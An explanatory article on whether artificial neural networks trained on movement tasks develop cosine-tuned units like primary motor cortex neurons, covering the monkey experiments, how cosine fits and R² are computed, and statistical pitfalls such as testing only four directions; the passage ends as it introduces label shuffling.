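# Testing whether artificial neural networks develop cosine-tuned units like those of the motor cortex

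## Cosine tuning in the motor cortex and why researchers look for it in networks

Neuroscientists first described cosine tuning in the primary motor cortex (M1), a region of the brain's surface involved in voluntary movement. A cosine-tuned neuron fires most when the arm moves in one direction, called its preferred direction, and progressively less for directions further away, so its activity plotted against movement direction roughly follows a cosine curve. Artificial neural networks are computer models made of many simple connected units. Some learn to control a simulated arm or to work out a movement from brain recordings, and researchers have asked whether their units become cosine-tuned too. The researchers use almost the same method as in experiments on monkeys, and it has several of the same weaknesses.

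### The 1982 recordings

Early studies of M1 used simple back-and-forth movements. Lindsay (2021) recounts in *A Look Back* that in the 1960s Edward Evarts recorded from monkeys as they moved a bar with the wrist, and found neurons whose activity followed the force of the movement. Testing two opposite directions can show that a neuron distinguishes between them, but not how its activity varies across the directions in between. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) therefore tested eight directions in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*.

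In what is now known as the centre-out task, four rhesus monkeys moved a lightweight handle over a flat surface with one small lamp at the centre and eight more spaced 45° apart on a circle of 8 cm radius. The monkey held the handle over the central lamp for one to three seconds, then one of the outer lamps came on and the monkey moved the handle there for a sip of liquid. Meanwhile, a fine electrode in the cortex recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single neuron. The researchers counted the spikes from when the outer lamp came on to the end of the movement, converted the count to spikes per second, and averaged over repetitions of the same direction.

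Of the 606 neurons related to movements of the shoulder or elbow, 283 were not active during the task. Among the remaining 323, 296 fired at significantly different rates for different directions. In 241 (74.6% of the 323), the firing rate peaked at one direction and declined gradually on either side. A cosine fit about three quarters of those 241 well, by the study's standard of an R² of at least 0.7 (R² is the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for).

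*Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, a review by Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), repeats the figure of "about 75%", which is the share of task-active neurons with orderly tuning. This is easy to confuse with the share that also met the cosine standard, which was about 56% of the task-active neurons, or 30% of all the arm-related neurons in the sample. It is not clear which of these figures a network should match.

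### The formula

In words, the cosine model is:

firing rate = baseline + modulation depth × cos(movement direction − preferred direction)

In symbols, with θ for the movement direction and θ₀ for the preferred direction:

r(θ) = b + m cos(θ − θ₀)

The cosine equals 1 when the two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The predicted rate therefore falls from b + m in the preferred direction to b at 90° on either side and b − m in the opposite direction.

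In the 1982 paper, Georgopoulos and colleagues fitted one neuron's activity with the equation r = 32.37 + 7.281 sin θ − 21.343 cos θ, which is the same curve written without an explicit preferred direction. The modulation depth is the square root of 7.281² + 21.343², or about 22.55 spikes per second, and the preferred direction is 161°, to the monkey's left and slightly away from its body. The model therefore predicts nearly 55 spikes per second for movements at 161°, about 32 for movements at right angles to that, and about 10 for the opposite direction. The fit's R² was 0.946, which is very high, but the researchers fitted the curve to eight averages, and averaging had already removed most of the variation between repetitions.

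A cosine is a broad curve, so a movement 60° away from the preferred direction still produces half of the maximum rise above baseline. Only one neuron in the sample fired for just one direction. The cosine is also an approximation. According to Tsytsarev and colleagues, later work found that the typical tuning curve is narrower than a cosine and that 16% of cases have two peaks.

### Three dimensions and the population vector

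Six years later, Schwartz, Kettner and Georgopoulos (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, tested whether the relation held without the flat surface and the handle. Two monkeys reached freely from a central button to one of eight others placed around it in space. The formula is the same, except that the angle inside the cosine is now the angle between the movement and the preferred direction in three dimensions. Of 568 neurons, 475 (83.6%) were tuned, and their preferred directions were spread roughly uniformly through space.

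That percentage is higher than the one from 1982, but the criterion had changed. A neuron now counted as tuned if its firing rate differed between directions and the cosine model fitted it, each at the 5% level of an F-test, which checks whether a fit explains more variance than expected if activity did not depend on direction. The share also depended on the time window, falling to 61.1% when Schwartz and colleagues used only the interval between the target's appearance and the start of the movement.

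In 127 of the 475 tuned neurons, the modulation depth was larger than the baseline, so the cosine formula predicted a negative firing rate for movements opposite to the preferred direction. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the researchers set these predictions to zero in their later analyses.

Broad tuning raises an obvious puzzle, since a monkey can aim its arm much more precisely than any one of these neurons could specify. The example neuron above fires at about 32 spikes per second for two opposite movements, and its rate alone cannot tell them apart. In a companion paper of the same title, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) combined all 475 neurons into a population vector. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length set by how much its firing changes during the movement, and the arrows are then added together:

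P(M) = Σ wᵢ(M) Cᵢ

Here M is the movement, Cᵢ is the preferred direction of neuron i, and wᵢ(M) is its weight, the change in its firing. Across the eight movements, the resulting arrow missed the true direction by 14.6° on average. In the example plotted over time, it already pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the hand moved. The result depends a good deal on how one defines the weights, with average errors between 9.8° and 34.9° across the twelve definitions tested.

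The same paper shows mathematically that the population vector recovers the direction perfectly if the tuning curves are symmetric around their peaks, the preferred directions are spread evenly through space, and baselines and modulation depths are unrelated to preferred direction. Many curves besides the cosine are symmetric around their peaks, so a population vector that points the right way is weak evidence that individual neurons or network units are cosine-tuned.

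### Direction or muscles?

These findings started a long debate about what the neurons were doing. One interpretation is that M1 represents the direction in which the hand should move, and other parts of the nervous system convert that direction into muscle commands. The other is that M1 drives the muscles, and its activity varies with direction because different reaches require different muscle activity.

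The 1982 experiment could not distinguish between them because, as Georgopoulos and colleagues acknowledged, the task partly confounded the direction of movement with the direction of force. They proposed testing monkeys that push without moving. Kalaska and colleagues later did this and found similar tuning. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* lists this result among several reasons for the debate. In *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements* (2000), Todorov argued that cortical activity would correlate with hand movement even if the cortex simply controlled muscles, because it must compensate for how muscles behave as they change length and speed.

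Neither side won outright. Researchers went on to decode force, position, speed, muscle activity and even visual cues from the activity of M1 populations, and as Lindsay describes, many of them stopped asking which single variable the neurons encode. They now treat M1 as a dynamical system, a set of interacting neurons whose changing activity generates movement.

The preferred direction is also less stable than the formula suggests. It changes with the arm's starting position and posture, by different amounts in different neurons. Tsytsarev and colleagues describe an experiment on 156 neurons in the neighbouring premotor cortex in which individual preferred directions shifted with the starting position while the population vector stayed accurate, and they note similar shifts in M1. The 1982 data looked much alike before and during the movement, but later analyses with finer time steps showed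 that some neurons' preferred directions change during a reach. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* also reports that some neurons had one preferred direction for a stationary target and another for a moving one.

Recordings made without the centre-out task showed how much this instability matters. In *Partial tuning of motor cortex neurons to final posture* (2006), Aflalo and Graziano recorded from 63 M1 neurons while monkeys freely reached for fruit, scratched themselves and handled objects. For one neuron, the cosine model had an R² of 0.03 across 683 movements. The R² rose to 0.40 when they selected 73 of those movements that resembled a centre-out task, being of moderate length and starting close together. Both figures come from individual movements, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.946 above, which came from averages.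 Aflalo and Graziano concluded that the neurons are tuned to direction locally but not globally.

Clean cosine tuning seems to depend partly on the neuron and partly on the task. A fixed starting point and eight evenly spaced targets hold most other things constant, so direction accounts for most of what varies. Testing a network on the same task favours cosine tuning in the same way.

### From neurons to units

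The elements of an artificial neural network are called units here, to keep them apart from biological neurons. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and c is the constant. The weights correspond loosely to the strengths of the connections between neurons. Units at the same stage of processing form a layer, which passes its activity to the next layer. In a recurrent network, each layer also receives its own activity from a moment earlier, which lets the network produce patterns that unfold over time, as a reach does.

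Training sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. An algorithm repeatedly presents examples of the task, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. An untrained network is the same architecture with its initial random weights. It serves as the baseline because random connections can produce some tuned units without any learning, so a count of tuned units after training means little without the count before it.

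To apply the cosine formula to an ordinary unit, researchers replace the firing rate with the unit's activity, usually averaged over the movement. Activity has no natural scale and, depending on f, can be negative. Neither is a problem for the fit, because multiplying all of a unit's values by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, changes the baseline and possibly the modulation depth but not the preferred direction or R². However, some common choices of f replace every negative sum with zero, which can flatten the bottom of the curve much as the zero limit on firing does in neurons.

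A spiking network is closer to biology because each unit accumulates input over time, emits a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets. Its firing rate is the number of pulses in a time window divided by the length of the window, as in the monkey recordings. Short windows make this measure coarse. Over a tenth of a second, the measured rate can only be a multiple of 10 pulses per second, so a single trial gives only a rough idea of the underlying tuning curve.

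Researchers can train a network on a movement task and test whether its units develop cosine tuning like that of neurons in the motor cortex. Training typically rewards correct output, not cosine tuning itself. If tuned units were rare before training and common afterwards, that would suggest that the demands of the task are enough to produce the tuning, without anything peculiar to biological tissue or the evolution of the monkey brain. If they were equally common before training, learning would not be needed to explain them.

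Networks also permit experiments that would be very hard to do in an animal. A researcher can record every unit, read every weight, restart the learning from a different random state, or choose whether the network outputs a hand direction or a set of muscle forces. The choice of output is relevant to the old dispute, because a network that produces only muscle forces and still develops direction tuning would support the view that such tuning can result from driving muscles.

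Mahan and Georgopoulos (2013) report, however, that directional tuning has been found in every brain area where anyone has looked for it. A layer full of tuned units might therefore resemble M1 or almost any other part of the brain that takes part in movement.

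## Fitting a cosine curve to a unit's activity

To decide whether a unit is cosine-tuned, researchers present movements in several directions, average the unit's activity for each direction, and find the cosine curve that best fits those averages. They then measure how close the fit is. Choices such as how many directions to use and whether to average over time can change the result a good deal.

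### The least-squares fit

The curve is the same as for neurons, r(θ) = b + m cos(θ − θ₀). Of its three unknowns, the preferred direction θ₀ is awkward to solve for because it sits inside the cosine. A standard trigonometric identity moves it out:

m cos(θ − θ₀) = (m cos θ₀) cos θ + (m sin θ₀) sin θ

The two brackets are constants for any one unit. Calling them b₁ and b₂, and writing b₀ for the baseline, gives:

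r(θ) = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ

This is an ordinary linear regression, because cos θ and sin θ are known for every movement. Georgopoulos and colleagues wrote their 1982 example in this form. In *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* (2023), Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues used it for the units of networks that process simulated signals from arm muscles. Biologists who study daily rhythms fit the same equation with time of day in place of direction (*Cosinor-based rhythmometry*, 2014), so much of the statistical advice on the method comes from their field.

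Least squares means choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the observed activities and the curve. If the n directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and there are at least three of them, the solution is:

b₀ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ

b₁ = (2/n) Σ rᵢ cos θᵢ

b₂ = (2/n) Σ rᵢ sin θᵢ

The baseline is therefore the mean activity across directions, while b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly the activity is weighted towards 0° and 90°. Recorded hand movements are rarely spaced evenly in direction, so fitting them requires the general solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr, given in *Optimization of experimental designs for biological rhythm discovery* (2025). Here r is the list of activities, and each row of the matrix X holds 1, cos θ and sin θ for one measurement.

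The modulation depth and preferred direction then follow from the coefficients:

m = √(b₁² + b₂²)

θ₀ = atan2(b₂, b₁)

The function atan2 is a version of the arctangent that uses the signs of both coefficients. The plain arctangent of b₂/b₁ is the same for preferred directions of 80° and 260°.

The last step is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here r̂ᵢ is the fitted value for direction i and r̄ is the mean activity. An R² of 1 means the curve passes through every point, and an R² of 0 means it fits no better than a flat line.

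### A worked example with eight directions

Suppose a unit has the average activities in the second column of this table. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Direction | Activity | Fitted cosine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 3.60 | −1.60 |
| 45° | 6 | 6.27 | −0.27 |
| 90° | 9 | 7.02 | 1.98 |
| 135° | 5 | 5.41 | −0.41 |
| 180° | 1 | 2.40 | −1.40 |
| 225° | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
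| 270° | 0 | −1.02 | 1.02 |
| 315° | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The activities add up to 24, so b₀ = 24/8 = 3. Multiplying each activity by the cosine of its direction and adding the products gives 2 + 4.243 − 3.536 − 1 + 0.707 = 2.414, so b₁ = 2.414 × 2/8 = 0.604. Doing the same with the sines gives 4.243 + 9 + 3.536 − 0.707 = 16.071, so b₂ = 4.018.

The modulation depth is √(0.604² + 4.018²) = 4.06, and the preferred direction is 81.5°. The squared differences in the last column sum to 9.97, and the squared deviations of the activities from their mean sum to 76, so R² is 1 − 9.97/76 = 0.87.

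This unit would comfortably meet the 1982 standard of 0.7. But the differences in the last column have a clear pattern. The cosine is too low at the peak, too high at 0° and 180°, and negative around 270°, where the unit is inactive. The unit has a narrower peak than a cosine and a flat floor, as one might expect if its function f replaces negative sums with zero. R² alone doesn't show this pattern, so plotting the points against the curve is useful.

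### Averaging over time

Averaging a unit's activity over a movement assumes that its preferred direction stays the same throughout. Suppose a unit prefers 0° in the first half of the movement and 90° in the second half, with equal modulation depth. The average of the two cosines is another cosine, so the fit will be perfect, with a peak at 45°, a direction the unit never preferred. If the unit switches from 0° to 180°, the two halves cancel and the unit looks untuned.

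Units in a trained network can change their tuning during a trial. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) trained a recurrent network of 200 units to produce the hand velocities for reaches in 13 directions. Some units reversed their tuning between the waiting period and the movement, and preferred directions across the network changed rapidly after the go signal.

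The choice of time window matters for the same reason. Codol, Michaels and colleagues (2024), in *MotorNet, a Python toolbox for controlling differentiable biomechanical effectors*, averaged each unit's activity over the 150 milliseconds after the go signal reached the network. Instead of fitting a cosine, they estimated a separate coefficient for each of 24 directions and took the direction whose coefficient had the largest absolute value as the preferred one. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but a unit that is strongly suppressed in one direction can count as preferring it.

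The alternative is to fit the activity moment by moment, pairing each time step with what the hand is doing. Speed usually enters the equation as well, because activity rises and falls as the hand accelerates and slows. Moran and Schwartz, in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* (1999), related the changing activity of M1 neurons to one term for speed alone and another for speed and direction together. In the notation above, with v for speed, this amounts to:

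r(t) = b₀ + v(t) [b₃ + b₁ cos θ(t) + b₂ sin θ(t)]

When Michaels and colleagues fitted a velocity model of this kind to their network, the mean R², adjusted for the number of parameters, was 0.63, similar to results from real neurons. Even where R² exceeded 0.8, the fitted curves missed the changes in preferred direction and the moments when units fell silent. A moment-by-moment fit still assumes a single preferred direction, so researchers have to fit separate time windows and compare them to find out whether that direction changes.

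### Time lags

Activity in M1 comes before the movement it helps to produce, so a moment-by-moment fit has to pair each activity sample with movement slightly later. One option is to set a single lag in advance. In *Emergent Bio-Functional Similarities in a Cortical-Spike-Train-Decoding Spiking Neural Network*, Liu, Chua and colleagues (2023) paired M1 recordings with hand velocities 120 milliseconds later for one monkey and 140 for another when preparing the data for motorSRNN, their recurrent spiking network.

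The other option is to find the best lag for each unit, as Michaels and colleagues did. The lags they found covered a wide range, much like those reported for M1 neurons, even though the network had no fixed lags. A fitted lag is therefore weak evidence of a real delay in the circuit. Keeping the best of many lags also gives each unit more chances to fit well, so the resulting R² is not comparable with one from a lag fixed beforehand.

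### Hand direction or class label

Some networks produce a continuous movement, while others sort movements into classes, such as left, right, up and down. For a classifier, researchers can fit the cosine either to the actual direction of the hand or to the label. These are not equivalent, because different directions can share a label. With four labels, each covers a 90° sector, so a movement at 44° gets the same label as one at 0°.

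Averaging within a sector smooths the tuning curve, which makes it look more like a cosine. The curve can be broken into a cosine, which rises and falls once around the circle, and parts that rise and fall two or three times. If movements are spread evenly across each 90° sector, averaging shrinks the cosine by 10%, the twice-around part by 36% and the three-times-around part by 70%. The effect is smaller if movements cluster near the middle of each sector, as they probably do when there is a target there.

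Fitting to direction alone can also understate how closely a unit follows the movement, because any variation due to speed counts as error. In the simulations by Sandbrink and colleagues, the input signals that track how fast each muscle changes length had a median R² of 0.58 when fitted to hand direction and 0.83 when fitted to velocity, which combines direction with speed.

### Fitted data or held-out data

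An R² computed on the same data used for the fit is biased upward, because least squares fits the curve partly to noise in those data. A stricter test is to fit the curve to some of the data and compute R² on the rest. Adding parameters never lowers R² on the fitted data, but it can lower R² on held-out data, even below zero if the curve predicts worse than a flat line.

Sandbrink and colleagues fitted their curves on 80% of the movements and tested them on the other 20%. They kept each movement whole, because neighbouring time steps within a movement resemble each other and splitting them would have leaked information between the two sets. A unit counted as tuned if its held-out R² exceeded 0.2. The 1982 threshold was higher, at 0.7, but it applied to averages, while this one applied to activity at single moments. Sandbrink and colleagues call 0.2 conservative and cite an experiment that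 used 0.07 for neurons in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

With only a table of averages, one can leave out each direction in turn and predict its average from the others. For the worked example, the squared prediction errors sum to 25.5, which lowers R² from 0.87 to 0.66, so the unit would no longer pass a threshold of 0.7.

### What four directions cannot show

The cosine model has three adjustable numbers. With movements at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, there are only four averages to fit, so the model can go wrong in just one way. The misfit depends entirely on this contrast:

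c = r(0°) − r(90°) + r(180°) − r(270°)

Any set of four values is a weighted sum of four patterns: a constant (1, 1, 1, 1), a cosine (1, 0, −1, 0), a sine (0, 1, 0, −1) and an alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The model includes the first three, so its error comes only from the alternating pattern. The sum of squared errors is c²/4, where c is the first value minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, and the fit is perfect whenever c is zero.

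A unit that switches on for movements to the right and upwards, and off for movements to the left and downwards, has activities (1, 1, 0, 0), so c = 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. The fit gives a baseline of 0.5, a modulation depth of 0.71, a preferred direction of 45° and an R² of exactly 1, even though the unit's activity does not vary gradually with direction. A unit in a network that learns to sort movements into four classes might well behave like this. Leaving out one direction at a time does not reveal the problem, because the cosine through any three of the values predicts the fourth exactly.

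The equivalent unit with eight directions is on for four neighbouring ones and off for the rest, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The misfit is now visible, but R² is still about 0.85. Adding more directions lowers R² only slightly, to 0.82 with 20 and towards a limit of 8/π², or about 0.81. A step would therefore meet the 1982 standard however many directions the researchers used.

The number of directions matters much more for a narrowly tuned unit. If a unit responds to only one target, its cosine fit has an R² of 0.67 with four targets and 0.29 with eight.

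The fit also depends on where the four directions are placed. In the worked example, the unit's activities at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are 2, 9, 1 and 0, which gives c = −6 and an R² of 0.82. At the four diagonals, the same unit's activities are 6, 5, 0 and 1, so the equivalent contrast is zero and R² is 1. The fit improves because the unit's departure from a cosine is mostly a component that repeats twice around the circle, and that component is zero at the diagonals. *Optimization of experimental designs for biological rhythm discovery* mostly restricts its analysis to rhythms with fewer cycles than half the number of evenly spaced samples. For four directions, that means fewer than two cycles, which would exclude this component.

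Liu and colleagues used four directions for motorSRNN, and they say they wanted to establish consistency with M1, not to exclude other functions. That aim is reasonable, but "cosine-tuned" in a four-direction study means only that a cosine fits four points well, and many other curves would fit them equally well.

### Curves other than the cosine

The most direct evidence on the shape of tuning curves in M1 comes from an experiment with more directions. Amirikian and Georgopoulos (2000), in *Directional tuning profiles of motor cortical cells*, analysed recordings of 73 neurons from monkeys that had moved a handle in 20 directions, 18° apart. Activity differed significantly between directions in 61 of them. The researchers fitted these with a family of curves based on the von Mises function, which is a kind of bell curve for angles:

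r(θ) = b + k exp(κ cos(θ − θ₀))

The extra parameter κ controls the curve's width. When κ is small, the curve is practically a cosine, and as κ grows, the peak narrows. Other curves in the family could have a flatter or sharper top, lean to one side, or have two peaks. Adding the movement's average speed in two different ways brought the number of candidates to 12.

Curves with more parameters nearly always fit better, so the researchers needed a way to decide when the improvement was worth it. They gave each curve a score:

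score = R² − 0.05 × (number of parameters + number of variables)

An extra parameter was kept only if it raised R² by more than 0.05. By this criterion, the plain von Mises curve was the best choice for 38 of the 61 neurons, the asymmetric curve for 12 and the two-peaked curve for 10. On average, the best curve's R² was 0.18 higher than the cosine's. For one neuron, R² was 0.64 with the cosine and 0.83 with the von Mises curve. For a neuron whose activity had two peaks, the two-peaked curve reached an R² of 0.97.

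The half-width of a curve is the angle between its peak and the point where it has fallen halfway to its minimum. A cosine always has a half-width of 90°. Among 30 neurons with symmetric curves and an R² above 0.75, half-widths ranged from 30° to 90°, with a median of 56°. Only five neurons had curves close to a true cosine.

Amirikian and Georgopoulos acknowledge that the penalty of 0.05 was a matter of judgement, noting that there is no unique statistical method for choosing the best equation. The 12 candidates also included the cosine only as the limiting case of the von Mises curve. If it had been a separate candidate, the simpler cosine might have been selected for some neurons. This would not change the finding on widths, which suggests that a network whose units all fitted a cosine perfectly would be less like M1 than one whose units had narrower and more varied curves.

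More recently, researchers have used AI to search for tuning equations instead of choosing from a list. In *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* (2025), they wrote candidate equations as short computer programs, which large language models then repeatedly revised to improve the fit to single cells in the visual cortex. A related conference poster from University College London, *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* (2026), gives the form of the resulting curves:

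f(θ) = exp(−|θ|ᵖ)

Here θ is the distance from the preferred angle and p sets the sharpness of the peak. At p = 2 the equation gives a smooth bell curve. In mouse visual cortex, p was close to 1, which produces a sharp point at the top. The equation fitted these cells better than all the classical models, as it did for cells in the thalamus that respond to head direction. It also predicted how activity was distributed across the whole population, although the search had not used that distribution.

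Both works concern vision and head direction, so it would be premature to assume that M1 neurons or the units of movement networks have pointed peaks. Testing eight directions could hardly reveal such peaks anyway, because the directions are 45° apart. If a unit followed this equation with p = 1 and θ in radians, and one of the eight directions fell on its peak, a cosine would fit its activity with an R² of 0.77.

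### Testing the cosine against a rival

A high R² for the cosine does not rule out a better curve, so the rival has to be fitted to the same data. A convenient rival adds two terms that repeat twice around the circle:

r(θ) = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ + b₃ cos 2θ + b₄ sin 2θ

These terms let the curve become narrower, lean to one side or have two peaks. The equation is still linear in its coefficients, so least squares solves it just as easily. In the worked example, b₃ is −1.5 and b₄ is zero, and R² rises from 0.87 to 0.99.

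With the penalty of Amirikian and Georgopoulos, the cosine, which has three parameters and one variable, scores 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67. The richer curve, which has five parameters and one variable, scores slightly higher, at 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69. Predicting each direction from the other seven gives a clearer result, with an R² of 0.91 for the richer curve and 0.66 for the cosine. An F-test on the two extra terms also favors the richer curve, but this is limited evidence because the test has only three residual degrees of freedom.

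Repeated trials allow a different kind of test. *CosinorPy* (2020), a software package for analysing daily rhythms, uses an F-test of goodness of fit when there are several measurements at the same point in the cycle. The test compares how far the average at each point lies from the fitted curve with how much the repeated measurements differ among themselves. If the averages miss the curve by more than noise can explain, the cosine has the wrong shape, even if its R² is high.

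A network without internal noise gives identical activity every time it receives the same input, so this last test can't be used on it. However, researchers can often test such a network on as many directions as they like with almost no extra effort. Codol and colleagues used 24 directions, whereas the study they were replicating had used eight. Adding directions is harder for a network that decodes recordings from a monkey, because its inputs cover only the movements that the monkey made.

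## Guarding against spurious fits

Least squares finds a best-fitting cosine for any set of averages, even if the unit's activity has nothing to do with direction. If there are few directions, the curve can pass close to every point by chance, so researchers usually add an F-test. The R² needed to pass depends heavily on the number of directions. With only four, whether a unit passes often has little to do with its tuning.

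### From R² to a p-value

The F-test compares the variation that the cosine accounts for with the variation it leaves over. Researchers divide each by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent quantities that contribute to it. One of the curve's three parameters is the mean, which leaves two for the cosine itself, and n directions leave n − 3 for the misfit. *Cosinor-based rhythmometry* gives the statistic as:

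F = (A/2) / (B/(n − 3))

Here A is the sum of squared differences between the fitted values and the mean, and B is the sum of squared differences between the data and the fitted values. Since R² = A/(A + B), this is the same as:

F = ((n − 3)/2) × R²/(1 − R²)

The p-value is the probability that a unit whose averages are a constant plus random noise would have an R² at least this high. The standard calculation assumes that the noise is independent across directions and normally distributed, with the same variance σ² in every direction. A/σ² then follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables) with 2 degrees of freedom, and B/σ² follows one with n − 3.

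With 2 degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding a value x is simply e^(−x/2). Write k for the observed R²/(1 − R²). A unit with no tuning beats the observed fit whenever its A is more than k times its B. For a given B, the chance of this is e^(−kB/2σ²), and averaging over all possible values of B gives (1 + k)^(−(n−3)/2). Because 1 + k equals 1/(1 − R²), the result is:

p = (1 − R²)^((n−3)/2)

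Astronomers use the same formula when they search for periodic signals. *The generalised Lomb-Scargle periodogram* (Zechmeister and Kürster, 2009) lists it for sine waves fitted to observations such as the changing speed of a star with an orbiting planet.

Setting p to 0.05 and solving for R² gives the threshold for any number of directions. The last column of the table shows how often a unit with no tuning would exceed an R² of 0.7, the standard from 1982.

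| Directions | R² needed for p < 0.05 | Chance that an untuned unit exceeds R² = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9975 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 4.9% |
| 13 | 0.45 | 0.24% |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.0003% |

With eight directions, the 1982 standard and the F-test happen to agree almost exactly. The example neuron in that study has an R² of 0.946, which gives a p-value of 0.0007. With four directions, the same R² would give a p-value of 0.23, and the neuron would not count as tuned.

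For four directions, the formula reduces to p = √(1 − R²). For motorSRNN, Liu and colleagues required both p < 0.05 and R² > 0.7. The R² condition is redundant, because any unit with p < 0.05 has an R² above 0.9975. They note that only fits with a very high R² can pass. Their two example units have R² values of 0.9999 and 0.9979, which correspond to p-values of 0.01 and 0.046, so the second unit barely qualifies even though its fit looks nearly perfect.

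The second rule, based on R², would be far too lenient on its own at four directions, where more than half of all untuned units would satisfy it. At 13 or 24 directions, it excludes units that the first rule would let through.

### Which units pass at four directions

The F-test is designed to pass 5% of units whose averages are pure noise, regardless of the number of directions. In a layer of 64 such units, an average of 3.2 will pass, and if the units are independent, seven or more will pass in about 4% of layers. Finding three or four tuned units in a layer of this size is therefore no evidence of tuning.

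A unit can also pass when its activity barely changes with direction, because F is a ratio and stays the same if all of the unit's deviations from its mean shrink by the same factor. Suppose a unit's averages at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are 5.000, 5.001, 5.000 and 4.999. Its activity varies by only 0.04%, but its R² is exactly 1 and its p-value is zero. The unit in the earlier worked example varies far more across the same four directions but fails, with a p-value of 0.42. That unit passes with a p-value of 0.006 when all eight directions are used, and its p-value is zero when only the four diagonals are used.

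The F-test needs an estimate of the noise, and four averages provide only one number to estimate it from. That number is the contrast c, the part of the four averages that no cosine can fit. If c happens to be close to zero, the noise estimate is too, and any modulation looks significant, whereas a large c makes even strong modulation look insignificant.

This also makes the test very insensitive to real tuning. In *Minding Averages*, a comment on the statistics of biological rhythms, Westermark (2025) derives the quantity that determines how often a true cosine passes. For n evenly spaced measurements, it equals nm²/2σ², where m is the modulation depth and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a unit to have an 80% chance of passing, its modulation depth has to be about 18 times the noise in the averages with four directions, but only a little over twice the noise with eight. The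 1982 example neuron had a modulation depth of 22.55 spikes per second, so with four directions its averages would have to be accurate to about 1.2 spikes per second.

The number of units that appear tuned across four directions can therefore rise after training because the units' averages have become less noisy or because existing modulation has grown. Small changes near the threshold can also raise the count. If a unit's R² rises from 0.996 to 0.998, its p-value falls from 0.063 to 0.045, and a researcher comparing the counts would list it as newly tuned.

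### A bias towards the diagonals

A further distortion affects units that replace negative sums with zero. Suppose a unit's activity is cos(θ − θ₀) wherever that is positive and zero everywhere else, so that the unit is silent for half of the circle. If its preferred direction θ₀ lies between 0° and 90°, its activities at the four directions are cos θ₀, sin θ₀, 0 and 0. The contrast c is then cos θ₀ − sin θ₀. The squared misfit, c²/4, is (1 − sin 2θ₀)/4, and the total variation is (3 − sin 2θ₀)/4, so:

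1 − R² = (1 − sin 2θ₀) / (3 − sin 2θ₀)

The fit is perfect for a unit that prefers 45°. For one that prefers 0° or 90°, R² is 0.67 and p is 0.58. To reach p < 0.05, sin 2θ₀ must exceed 0.995, so the preferred direction must lie within 2.9° of 45°. The same holds for the other three diagonals by symmetry.

These four narrow windows cover only 6.4% of the circle. If a layer had 64 such units with evenly spread preferred directions, about four would pass, hardly more than the three expected from noise. Yet all 64 units are strongly and smoothly tuned, and their tuning curves differ only in where they peak. The preferred directions of the units that passed would form four clusters on the diagonals, entirely because of the selection. If the targets were rotated by 45°, the clusters would rotate with them.

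With eight directions, the problem disappears for these units. Their R² is between 0.79 and 0.87 whatever their preferred direction, and all of them pass.

The bias depends on the flat floor of the tuning curve. Westermark notes that with evenly spaced measurements and normally distributed noise, the chance of detecting a true cosine does not depend on where it peaks. Units that stay active in every direction are therefore unaffected, and noise blurs the windows for the rest. The two example units from Liu and colleagues have preferred directions of about 231° and 101°. The second is 34° from the nearest diagonal, so it cannot be a unit of the kind just described. To measure how far the bias affects a whole layer, a researcher could compare the preferred directions of the units that passed and the units that failed.

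### Correcting for many units

Testing many units produces false positives even if each test is sound. If M independent tests each have a false-positive probability of p, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For 64 units at p = 0.05, that chance is 96%. Zechmeister and Kürster use the same formula to account for the many frequencies an astronomer tries.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 64 units would need a p-value below 0.0008. With eight directions, this raises the required R² from 0.70 to 0.94, which is demanding but possible. With four directions, the required R² rises to 0.9999994, and neither of the two motorSRNN examples would pass.

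A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (2009) reports this type of correction for neurons that controlled an artificial device, although the correction applied to changes in preferred direction, not to tuning itself.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters more when researchers single out particular units as tuned than when they only compare two counts, because noise adds about the same number of false positives to both counts. In either case, correction only guards against chance fits, not against the diagonal bias or tiny modulations. A unit with a p-value of exactly zero remains significant after any correction.

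### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can test a cosine fit without assuming normally distributed noise by randomly shuffling the direction labels many times and refitting the cosine each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the cosine fits at least as well as it does on the real data.

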